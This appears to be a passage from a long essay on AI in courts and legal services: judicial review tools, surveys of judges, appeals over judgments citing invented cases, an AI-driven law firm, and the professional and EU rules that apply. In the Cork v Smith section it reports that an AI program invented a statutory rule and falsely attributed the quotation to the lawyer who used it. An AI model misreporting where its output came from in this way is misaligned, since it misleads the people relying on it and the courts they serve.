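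A court could repeat such a test every year and whenever it changed the model. The test would work for citations, dates and omitted facts, but not for questions without a checkable answer, such as whether evicting Maria is reasonable.

### Stanford's Default Assistant

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, reports a similar test that used errors already in the files. A court can give a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, which happens in more than 91 per cent of debt collection cases in California. Court staff are then the only people likely to notice that a claim is too old or a document is missing, and they have a few minutes per case.

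The Stanford team audited 100 default judgments that a California court had granted to companies that buy old debts. They found 37 cases in which the company should have corrected its papers first, four in which it should have received less money, and four in which it should not have won at all. Hardly any of these mistakes would lead to an appeal, so a court that judged its quality by appeals would overestimate it.

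The Default Assistant checks seven requirements, most of them set by statute, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages, and the language model GPT-4.1 picks out quotations and tables. A program then looks for these in the original filing and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages.

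The design has two advantages for a reviewer. The model selects its evidence before it answers, whereas NyayaRAG predicted first and explained afterwards. The reviewer can also check a date by clicking on it, which is much quicker than searching through an average of 55 pages. Citations are less helpful for noticing a page that the search missed.

To test it, the team gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were right 4.9 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took about 26 per cent less time. The researchers knew which cases had defects because three trained annotators had checked each file. The table shows how many defects the students caught, calculated from the published rates.

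| Requirement | Defects | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Request matches complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 105 | 81 | 87 |

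All of the improvement in catching defects came from one requirement, that the company must not request more than it claimed in its complaint. On the other requirements, students with the assistant caught 69 of 86 defects and students without it caught 70. The assistant raised accuracy mostly by stopping students from rejecting valid papers, which helps a busy court more than it helps the debtor.

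Worledge and colleagues don't report how often students accepted a wrong recommendation, the figure that would reveal automation bias. The students did not simply copy the assistant. With its help, they were right about the last payment date 88 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the assistant alone. When they compared the request with the complaint, they were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the assistant alone, so departing from its advice introduced more errors than it corrected.

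The students had a checklist and ten minutes per case, while court staff may have as little as four minutes and no standard checklist. In a separate random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The unaided students caught 79 per cent of such defects, so a printed checklist and a few more minutes might prevent many wrong judgments without any AI. The team plans a year-long study in the court, which should show whether staff keep checking the citations once they are used to the tool.

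### Judges who adopt AI without a trial

Most judges who use AI do so outside any experiment. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. About 62 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 per cent did so daily or weekly. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) opens with the larger figure.

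The judges were sampled at random, but they chose whether to respond, and 390 did not. If none of those 390 had ever used AI, the share of users in the whole sample would be 14 per cent. The survey is still better evidence than the one described in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, in which every judge used generative AI because the organisers had looked for early adopters.

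Legal research was the most common use, at 30 per cent. Only two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions. These figures may be too low, because fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work after reporting, a few questions earlier, that they used particular AI tools for work, three of them weekly.

AI use has outpaced training and rules. About 61 per cent of the judges said that court administrators had offered no AI training or that they weren't sure whether any had been offered. Almost a quarter had no official AI policy for their staff, while a fifth formally prohibited AI. The survey did not ask how judges check what the tools produce. One judge relayed a colleague's story of an AI summary that added a witness who had never testified to a transcript's contents, which is a good reason to doubt that summaries are a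 safe use of AI.

Some judges did not know whether their law clerks used AI. In one judge's chambers, a clerk finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which did not exist.

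## Judgments that cited non-existent cases, two appeals of July 2026

No litigant suffered when the clerk's AI tool invented ten cases, because the clerk had already finished the real memo. In July 2026, however, appeal courts in India and South Africa dealt with invented cases that had got into signed judgments. The Indian court set the judgment aside and sent the parties back to start again. The South African court decided that the result was right and left it in place.

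### Six authorities in an insolvency case

The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) concerned a guarantee. The bank had lent money to Pan India Utilities, and a second company, Essel Infraprojects, had promised to repay the loan if Pan India failed to. Pan India defaulted, and in 2023 the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed in August 2024.

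The tribunal cited six judgments in support, three of which did not exist. Two were real and correctly cited but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal attributed to them. The tribunal also attributed an invented paragraph to the sixth, whose reference number belonged to a case with a different name.

Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved Essel's liabilities to another company. The appeal tribunal dismissed the appeal in September 2025 and listed all six authorities in its own judgment. It also had a much better reason to dismiss the appeal, because a clause in the guarantee said it would survive a merger, so the bank may have deserved to win without any of the six cases.

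Singh's senior counsel, Madhavi Divan, told the Supreme Court that the authorities were fake, and the judges looked up each one and confirmed this. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The ruling gives no other evidence of where the authorities came from. It includes no explanation from the tribunal's members and does not identify the tool or the person who used it.

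The two Supreme Court judges held that a ruling that relies on fabricated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". They said "even an iota" of fabricated material is enough, whether or not it affected the result. They set aside both rulings, restored the bank's application and told the tribunal to decide it again, preferably within two weeks. They gave no opinion on who should win.

The court dealt with similar cases before and after this one. The OECD's *Supreme Court Flags Use of AI-Generated Fake Judgments in Indian Trial Court* (2026) records that in March the court warned that a trial court's reliance on invented judgments was misconduct. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026) reports that in September the court set aside a penalty of 4.25 billion rupees because a customs authority had used fake case law.

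### What the people in the loop missed

The judges wanted the courts to adopt AI under "total and absolute control", with "a human in the loop at every stage". But people had been involved at every stage of this case. The members of the first tribunal issued the order, lawyers for both sides had reason to read it, and the members of the appeal tribunal reviewed it. None of them is known to have looked up the cases cited in the order before the dispute reached the Supreme Court.

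In *Non-existent citations, real consequences*, Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel blame the non-existent citations on heavy workloads and a lack of training in how language models work. The Supreme Court of India offered another explanation, that courts trust lawyers to cite real cases and that verifying every one would be a hardship. This fairly describes ordinary litigation but does not fit this case, because the lawyers apparently had not supplied the citations.

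A judge's own research gets less scrutiny than a lawyer's. When a lawyer cites a case, the other side has a reason to look it up before the judge decides. Nobody has that chance with a case the judge adds while writing the judgment.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that courts require a standard list of citations with every filing. A short program could then check whether each case is in a verified database and whether each quotation appears in the cited judgment. Such a program would probably have flagged all six authorities in the tribunal's draft order. The Stanford team's Default Assistant already does something similar by discarding quotations it cannot find in the court file.

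Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* argues that an invented holding in a real case is nearly impossible to detect without reading the whole judgment. This is right when the holding is paraphrased. If a judge writes that a real case "held that a guarantee survives a merger", somebody has to read and understand the case to check the claim. But the argument is too pessimistic about direct quotations, which software can search for in seconds.

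Aggarwal and colleagues also say that no future version will remove the problem, because hallucination is part of how language models work. That may be true of a model on its own, but it matters less if a program checks every reference before the judge sees it. The paraphrase will probably remain the harder problem.

The ruling is weakest in the consequences it sets. The judges wrote that prohibition is not enough and that action must follow. They directed the Bar Council of India, which regulates advocates, to form a committee on lawyers who submit fake precedents and to prescribe disciplinary action. They ordered no similar measures for tribunal members, although, according to the bank, no lawyer had done anything wrong.

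### The school-fees appeal in Johannesburg

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL and TGO* (2026) began as a dispute between divorced parents. The father, a wealthy man whom the court calls Mr L, had agreed in 2019 to pay for his two children's private schooling. He stopped paying in March 2025, and the school ended their enrolment that October. In November he asked the High Court to let him move them to a state school. An acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge) refused and ordered the children to stay where they were.

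In South Africa, an application for leave to appeal normally suspends the order. The mother, Ms O, therefore asked the acting judge to enforce the order in the meantime. She had to prove that the circumstances were exceptional, that the children would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that Mr L would not suffer such harm if she succeeded. The acting judge ruled for her in March 2026. Mr L used his automatic right to an urgent appeal against that ruling, and three judges heard the appeal in May.

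Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers filed a note listing discrepancies in the acting judge's citations. Ms O's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate. The court refers to 11 discrepancies, although its table has 12 rows, two of which record the same wrong reference. Eight rows concern wrong or conflicting references to real cases, and three concern misattributed or altered quotations. The remaining row is for "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", a non-existent case that the acting judge had cited in five paragraphs.

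The acting judge had also written that some of the references came from Ms O's junior counsel, Ms K Mitchell. Both sides told the appeal court that she had supplied none of the incorrect ones.

 

Justice Wright wrote the majority judgment, and Justice Mahosi agreed. Wright declined to discuss AI, seeing no need to. Wright thought the order was correct because taking the children out of school mid-year would harm them, and their father could afford the fees. Mr L's own counsel accepted, as did Ms O's counsel and Wright, that the acting judge's errors did not make the order a nullity, which would have had no legal force from the start. The majority therefore never heard an argument for the Indian rule.

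Justice Opperman agreed with the order but wrote a separate opinion, the only one to discuss AI. Opperman called AI the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, since he had not yet had a chance to respond. Opperman quoted the Indian ruling at length without adopting its remedy. Opperman wrote that names of non-existent cases "are not law", because others must be able to find and check the law. Mr L was entitled to a decision under real law, so Opperman worked through the mother's application again.

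Opperman reached the same result as the majority but disagreed about the law. Wright held that common circumstances can be "exceptional" if they matter enough to the children. Opperman thought this conflicted with a higher court's rulings, and found the case exceptional because the father had engineered the crisis himself. The reasons matter even when the outcome is correct, because later courts may apply them to other families.

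Opperman also decided to send the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, as a complaint about the acting judge. Declining to reappoint an acting judge imposes no sanction and leaves no public finding. Once the temporary appointment ends, the judicial complaints system works poorly, but the council still has power over an enrolled lawyer. Opperman did not discuss the errors privately with the acting judge, reasoning that he should explain them to the proper body and not in a judge's chambers.

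The acting judge may have been warned not to rely on AI for citations or case summaries. Opperman described an induction programme in which the Johannesburg court gives acting judges that warning, but the opinion does not record whether this judge attended.

### What each remedy costs

Voiding every judgment that cites a non-existent case is a simple rule for courts to apply, because nobody has to work out whether the invented case influenced the result. That is as hard to establish as whether Eric Loomis would have received the same sentence without his risk score. The rule also gives every losing party a strong reason to check the citations.

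The parties bear the consequences. The bank had waited since 2023, and 22 months after winning it had to start again because of an error it apparently did not make. If 100 judgments cited invented cases but 85 still reached the right result, voiding them all would give 15 people a new hearing they badly need, but it would also make 85 rightful winners go through theirs again.

The rule could also reward a party who spots a fake case early, keeps quiet and raises it only after losing. There is no sign that Singh's lawyers did this. A court could discourage it by requiring parties to raise such errors promptly.

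Deciding the case afresh on appeal avoids a second trial. This worked in Johannesburg because the evidence was in written statements and the important facts were undisputed. It might also have worked in the Indian case, since much of that case depended on the wording of a guarantee. It would work less well for Maria's eviction if the outcome depended on whether the judge believed her about the text messages, because an appeal court would not normally hear her testify.

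The Johannesburg outcome gives losing parties less reason to look for errors. Mr L's lawyers showed that a judgment cited a non-existent case, but the court still ordered him to pay the other side's costs, including those of two counsel. The order was conventional because he lost on the merits. But a less wealthy litigant might reasonably decide that checking a judge's citations is not worth the money.

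Neither remedy establishes how the invented cases got into the judgment. Only Opperman's referral might do so. The Indian court voided the decision without examining the delegation to AI, so voiding is open to the same objection usually made against deciding afresh. Voiding is also a doubtful deterrent if the bank loses two years while the tribunal members lose nothing. It would be better for the appeal court to decide the case itself where the file allows, for a disciplinary body to investigate whoever wrote the judgment, and for public funds to cover the cost of exposing the error.

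### The losing side as the last check

In both cases, the losing party's lawyers brought the errors to the appeal court. The Supreme Court judges then confirmed them in Delhi, and a court researcher and the senior librarian of the advocates' society did so in Johannesburg.

Relying on the losing side to spot non-existent cases fails people who cannot afford a lawyer. Law and Other Things reports that more than 85 per cent of litigation in India ends in the district courts. A tenant who loses there may have no access to a legal database and no reason to suspect that a case cited in the judgment does not exist. Automatic checking would help her most, because it does not depend on her noticing the error.

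### Proving that a machine decided

Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. Opperman wrote that if the reasoning had been AI-generated and "the true decision maker was a machine", Mr L's section 34 rights would have been infringed. The statement is conditional, comes from one judge and was not necessary to the result, so it does not bind other courts.

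The South African law firm Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* supports Opperman's reading with other parts of the constitution. The constitution provides for the appointment of a qualified "woman or man" as a judicial officer, who must swear an oath to administer justice. The Constitutional Court has also held that proper consideration is part of a fair hearing. These are strong grounds against replacing the judge with software, but they offer much less guidance on how far a human judge may rely on it.

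Webber Wentzel's suggested test is whether the judge relied on AI so heavily that the required consideration was not the judge's own. The firm concedes that a litigant could rarely prove this. Judges' deliberations are confidential, no rule gives parties access to drafts, and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless cogent evidence shows otherwise. Even with an agreed list of errors, Opperman could offer only a plausible explanation.

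Invented citations are also poor evidence that a judge delegated the decision to AI. A judge might weigh the case carefully, reach her own decision and then cite fake cases because she asked a chatbot for supporting authorities. Another judge might paste the whole file into a better model and sign the output, and nobody would suspect anything if the citations were all genuine. As models make fewer mistakes, fake citations like those that exposed the Johannesburg judgment will become rarer, while delegation may become more tempting.

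Disclosing the use of AI would help with this. Guidance for judges in England and Wales says they are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI. Guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, say that parties have a right to know which parts of a decision were made with the help of generative AI. Webber Wentzel cites media reports that a draft South African policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and name the tool.

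A judge who has let AI decide a case is unlikely to disclose it, so a disclosure rule alone will not catch the worst cases. But a signed declaration would make misconduct easier to prove. An investigator may need only a usage log to show that the declaration was false, whereas showing that a judge failed to think is nearly impossible. Courts could keep such logs for approved tools and open them to a disciplinary body without giving the parties access to deliberations. The logs would still miss a judge using a private account on a personal phone.

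### India's draft rules for its courts

The Indian judges acknowledged that court orders could not settle how courts should use AI and that regulations were coming. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) had appeared in draft a month earlier and was open for comment until 15 July. An association of Supreme Court advocates urged caution, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). The rules were still a draft on 24 November, when the Hindi-language news outlet Jagran described them in a report on AI in the Indian courts.

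The draft would settle some questions from earlier cases. Courts could not use AI to predict the outcome of disputes, so they could not use NyayaRAG even under a qualified professional's supervision. They also could not use risk scores for bail or to predict reoffending, which would rule out COMPAS and the tool in the Dane County trial. Courts could use AI for legal research, summaries, translation and transcription, with approval and supervision.

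Much of the draft concerns institutional oversight. Before a court could use a system, the responsible authority would need an assessment of the system's training data, risk of bias and hallucination, and arrangements for human review. Courts would keep a register of approved systems, audit them at least once a year and record incidents in a database. The audits would be in-house, and courts could not share source code or datasets with outsiders for an audit elsewhere, so the judiciary would be checking systems that it had chosen and perhaps built.

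The draft regulations define a human in the loop as a process with mandatory human review and verification. They make the officer who uses AI solely accountable for the decision and don't accept hallucination as an excuse. But another provision lets that officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing. Under the July ruling, an officer could follow the regulations, give a written reason for not checking a citation, and still produce a judgment that the Supreme Court would treat as no decision at all.

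Courts would have to tell the parties when AI materially assists with tasks such as document analysis, and declare their use of it on a standard form. That would have given Singh's lawyers a reason to check the tribunal's citations in 2024 rather than discover the problem in the Supreme Court.

The draft also lets a party apply to the court for a remedy, but only for harm from a use it lists as prohibited, and it lists legal research as permitted. A litigant in Singh's position would therefore have to appeal, as she did, unless a court found that the tribunal had decided solely on AI-generated material.

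## Garfield Law, an AI service for which named solicitors answer

The Supreme Court of India ordered no action against the tribunal members whose judgment cited invented cases. Lawyers who give a client invented law risk more, because the client can sue them and claim on their insurance, and a regulator can end their careers. In 2025, England's regulator licensed Garfield Law, a firm whose software does the legal work but whose solicitors bear these risks. Many developers instead attach a notice that the output is not legal advice, which leaves the risk with the user.

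### Information, advice and the notice

Legal information is a general statement of the law, such as "Landlords must keep the heating in working order." Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and usually recommends what to do. For example, a chatbot gives advice if it tells Maria that her four texts count as notice of the broken boiler and that she should ask the judge to suspend the eviction. It can move from giving information to giving advice as soon as she describes her case.

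American states generally let only licensed lawyers give legal advice. English law restricts only six activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking for somebody in court, so people with no legal training may sell advice on most subjects as long as they don't call themselves solicitors. The argument for restricting advice is that clients often can't judge its quality until it is too late. If an adviser wrongly tells Maria that she need not attend the hearing, she could lose her home, and a refund would not get it back. The argument against restricting advice is that it keeps lawyers' prices high.

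A notice helps its author by warning readers not to rely on the output and by making it harder for them to argue later that they reasonably thought they had hired a lawyer. It is also accurate for a research prototype with no clients, such as NyayaRAG. But a notice does not change what a service does. If software applies the law to Maria's facts and tells her what to file, a regulator may treat the result as advice despite the notice. Small print also does not cancel an advertisement that promises the opposite.

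DoNotPay, an American subscription service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to help customers sue anyone at the press of a button. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law on misleading advertising. Its *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* alleges that a customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe the incident in a short phrase. The chatbot answered everything else she asked with the same irrelevant reply about updating her personal details, then generated a half-page letter demanding money. According to the complaint, employees had not tested most of the legal features for accuracy, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. The complaint also alleges that the website displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece.

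DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC, it had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* bars it from claiming to do what a human lawyer does, such as applying the law to a customer's own case, unless it already has evidence for the claim. That evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods the profession accepts.

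This is a sensible standard, but it governs advertising, so DoNotPay could comply by promising less without changing its letters. The states were responsible for deciding whether the service needed a licence, and in June 2023 California's bar sent it a notice alleging unauthorised practice of law. DoNotPay replied the same day that it had removed from its website the slogan and the products that generated legal documents. The FTC alleged that the slogan still appeared in some places, although the company had first promised to drop it in January 2022.

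### What the regulator required of Garfield

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has licensed Garfield as a law firm. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes its founders as a quantum physicist and Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator. The service helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, and other law firms can offer it under their own names.

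The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, described the safeguards when it announced the approval. It requires every firm it regulates to have insurance and accountable solicitors. The other safeguards address the use of AI more directly.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quality checks on the work | Wrong sums, dates or legal grounds | How many errors are acceptable |
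| Confidentiality | Clients' papers reaching outsiders | Security failures at a supplier |
| Conflict checks | Acting for both creditor and debtor | Links that the firm's records don't show |
| No proposing of case law | Invented precedents | Invented statutes and rules |
| Client approves each step | Action the client doesn't want, or wrong facts | Legal errors a client can't see |
| Closer supervision at launch | Faults that nobody foresaw | Faults that arise later, such as after a change of model |
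| Insurance | A client whom the firm can't afford to compensate | Losses of the person sued |
| Named solicitors responsible for all outputs | Nobody to answer for a mistake | Whether they find the mistake in time |

Garfield's human in the loop is the client. A builder who is owed £4,000 knows whether the customer paid, so her approval is a good check on the facts, but she probably doesn't know whether the letter claims the right amount of interest or allows enough time for a reply. The SRA refers to supervision and monitoring but does not say that a solicitor reads each document before it goes out.

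A solicitor can monitor the service by reading a random sample of its letters. Suppose a fault affects one letter in 100 and she reads 50. The chance that none of the 50 has the fault is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, so she will probably miss it. If she reads 300, the chance of finding at least one faulty letter rises to about 95 per cent. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault that the firm can correct for everybody, but the correction comes too late for most of the clients whose letters already had the fault.

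Making solicitors responsible for outputs they may never have read sounds like the "moral crumple zone" that Crootof and colleagues describe. It is fairer here than in a court that gives its judges a tool, because Young, as a founder, can presumably change the software, hire more reviewers or stop taking cases. But the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists him as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration, so there is no second officer who might have challenged him on compliance.

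Garfield also won't advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. This avoids the hardest judgments, although many clients would most like help with them. The firm must still make some assessment, because solicitors may put only properly arguable statements before a court.

Most of these protections are for the client. The debtor has no contract with Garfield and may have no lawyer. If the service makes it cheap to bring thousands of small claims, some weak ones will succeed because the defendant never replies, as most defendants in Californian debt cases don't. The solicitors' duty not to mislead the court gives debtors some protection, but only if somebody notices the misleading statement.

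The SRA promised to monitor the firm closely. Its register shows that Garfield has permission to conduct litigation, appear in court and do probate work, a wider range than its debt recovery service needs. These permissions are not evidence of how well the firm performs. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many claims it has issued, how many the courts rejected for legal or factual errors, and how many clients or debtors complained. The SRA's announcement includes no duty to publish these figures.

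### Cork v Smith and the review that failed

Pinsent Masons, the firm in *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (Mullen, 2026), had named solicitors too, along with a written AI policy and experienced supervisors. It asked the High Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a colleague and release the practitioner from liability for them. Judge Mullen asked what power the court had to release a liquidator this way.

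A recently qualified solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program produced a supposed quotation from rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules that gave the court this power, but the real rule deals with who may apply. The quotation came with a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website.

Lawyer A emailed the quotation to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The associate had once looked for such a power herself and found none, so she assumed the junior had found something she had missed. On 30 March 2026 Lawyer A sent her and the supervising partner a draft letter to the court that the AI had written. The partner, who had taken the quotation at face value, replied at 1.10pm that the letter looked "good to go". An hour later the associate approved it after a cursory look, because the partner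 had already checked it.

Lawyer A then asked the program for the exact wording again. Between 2.27pm and 2.42pm, four of its replies included advice to verify the text. One also wrongly stated that the quotation had come from Lawyer A. The junior removed the quotation marks but left the italics and the words "provides as follows", and sent the letter at 2.51pm.

The judge looked up the rule and asked for an explanation. This time Lawyer A gave the program the real text, and it returned a draft that admitted the error. Lawyer A asked it to remove the apology and add a reason for citing the rule. The associate, who still believed that the quotation summarised real research, told Lawyer A to explain it as a summary drawn from "X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which replaced the placeholder with provisions. The associate approved the result, with the apology restored,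 without showing it to the partner, and the court received a second misleading letter.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) calls this an unfortunate case of delegation. The delegation went both ways, since the junior could expect two seniors to catch a mistake and each senior relied on somebody else having checked. When reviewers rely on each other like this, adding more of them helps much less than it seems to. If two people each miss 20 per cent of errors and work independently, only 4 per cent get past both. If the second skims because the first has approved, the figure is closer to 20 per cent.

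Automation bias may explain Lawyer A's conduct, but not the supervisors', who trusted a colleague and didn't know that AI was involved. If juniors had to say when research came from AI and whether they had checked it, the supervisors might have checked it too. Even that rule would depend on training. The firm's policy warned about hallucinations, but the associate told the court that she had not known about them.

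Garfield's ban on case law would not have prevented this error, because the program invented a rule, not a precedent. A narrow service has a better solution, because small debt claims depend on a fairly short list of provisions. A solicitor could approve the wording of each provision once, and ordinary software could insert it without letting a language model rewrite it.

The application was uncontested, so no opponent could expose the mistake, as opponents did in Delhi and Johannesburg. The judge caught it alone, partly because he happened to know that chapter of the rules. The High Court had already held in *Ayinde*, a 2025 ruling that Mullen quotes at length, that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when a colleague did the research.

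Accountability after the error worked better than the review that should have prevented it. The firm reported itself to the SRA, agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs and gave the court 59 pages of Lawyer A's chats. Mullen could therefore reconstruct almost minute by minute how the false rule reached the court, whereas nobody has established where the Indian tribunal's authorities came from. The judgment publicly admonishes the firm and the two supervisors. It leaves the SRA to decide whether anyone broke the professional rules and makes no final findings, partly because Lawyer A gave no evidence. The judge declined to pursue contempt proceedings. He wrote that he might have taken no further action if the firm had given the real reason and apologised after the first letter.

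### Professional rules and providers' terms

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to AI. Under the opinion, lawyers who rely on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach their duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. The association is a voluntary body and cannot discipline anyone, but state courts and bars can enforce their own versions of its rules. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules* likewise states that AI creates no new duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible.

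Newer guidance deals with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that lawyers may, with qualifications, let agents gather information from prospective clients. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids lawyers to let an agent give legal advice or file pleadings without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". Lawyers must also ensure that "no document is transmitted to the court without lawyer review and approval". A Californian firm modelled on Garfield could not rely only on the client's approval and checks on a sample of letters.

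California may put part of this into its professional rules. The ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules* quotes a proposed comment that a lawyer must "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client. The comment would not itself be grounds for discipline, but it would guide how a disciplinary court interprets the rule on competence. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) addresses whether a competent lawyer must look for such misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court. If so, the people who exposed the invented cases in Delhi and Johannesburg would have been meeting a professional duty as well as serving their clients.

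AI providers' terms apply even to businesses that have no lawyer. An older policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required businesses that gave consumers legal advice to have the content "reviewed by a qualified professional in that field" before it reached the consumer. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* lists legal uses among the high-risk ones that need "human-in-the-loop oversight and AI disclosure", and clarifies that this applies to output for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A debt-recovery service that sold only to companies would apparently be exempt, even if it pursued consumers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ruled out tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". "Involvement" is looser than "review", and "appropriate" is as vague here as in the NyayaRAG team's warning.

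Only the provider can readily enforce these terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* assigns detection and monitoring to the company's Safeguards Team. A provider can cut off a customer, which would severely damage a service built on its model, but it can't easily tell from prompts whether a solicitor read the letter afterwards. It also earns money from the customers it is supposed to monitor. Someone harmed by a bad letter is not normally a party to the contract, so she would have to complain to the provider and hope it acts. Under professional rules, she can complain to a regulator that has power over a named person.

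### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Each of these rules costs money to follow. A solicitor who charges £250 an hour would bill £1,000 for four hours spent recovering a £900 debt, and in the English small claims court the winner usually can't recover that fee from the loser. Paul Philip, the SRA's chief executive, said when approving Garfield that "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on useful innovations while so many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help.

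People without a lawyer need to know whether a tool is better than no help, and comparing it with a good solicitor doesn't tell them that. In an invented example, 1,000 tenants have a valid defence to eviction. A hundred get a lawyer, and 90 of them win. The other 900 go alone, and 30 per cent of them win, so 360 tenants keep their homes in total. If an unreviewed tool raised the success rate of those 900 to 45 per cent, the total would be 495. Requiring a lawyer's review that nobody could pay for would then mean 135 more tenants lost their homes. If the tool got deadlines wrong and lowered the rate to 25 per cent, the total would fall to 315. Only testing can show whether a tool helps or harms, and the most serious allegation against DoNotPay is that it didn't do that testing.

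Mondaq's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* warns of a two-tier system, with standardised AI help for poor people and personal advice for the rich. This objection understates how badly off people with no legal help already are. It would be stronger if a government used cheap software as an excuse to cut legal aid, because some people would then lose access to a lawyer. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, welcomed the prospect of more affordable services but stressed that solicitors remain accountable.

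The right amount of review depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a £900 invoice, testing, sampling and insurance are probably enough, since money can put most errors right. An eviction is much harder to reverse, so a lawyer should read the papers first, and the state should pay for this if the tenant can't afford it.

Legal Futures reports that Garfield is considering expanding into small claims over housing disrepair. If it does, Maria could use it to claim against her landlord for the months without heating. She would first want to know whether four texts to a letting agent were enough notice, which is a question about the merits of her claim.

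## The European Union's rules on human oversight

England's regulator licensed Garfield as a law firm and made named solicitors accountable for its output, whereas the European Union regulates the AI system itself. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The extent of these duties depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to be used for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also has a rule on fully automated decisions.

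Because the rules depend on a system's purpose, a system can go from exempt to heavily regulated without any change to its code. Suppose Maria lives in an EU country where a university has built a model that predicts whether the housing court will order an eviction. The university first tests the model on closed cases. Maria's court then pilots it on live cases, and its judges later use it to draft judgments.

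### Closed cases and the research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system before it goes on the market or into service, so a software company can rely on it too. The university's work on closed cases fits either exemption. Data protection law still applies because judgments contain personal information such as names, debts and illnesses.

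A research-only notice has more legal effect under this Act than under a conference's ethics rules. The Act identifies a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, publicity and technical documents. If a court took a prototype that its makers had reserved for research and used it on tenants, the court would probably become the provider and owe a provider's duties. The makers would normally have to help with documentation and technical access. But under Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they owe no such help if they have "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn their system into a high-risk one. (The amending regulation is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.)

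The NyayaRAG warning might fail that test, because it does not seem to rule out supervised use in live cases. A plain statement that courts must not use the system to decide cases would protect researchers better. Courts would also have good reason to comply, because a court that ignored the statement would take on a provider's duties without the documents needed to fulfil them.

### The pilot on live cases

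Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The exemption therefore ends once a judge sees a forecast in Maria's undecided case.

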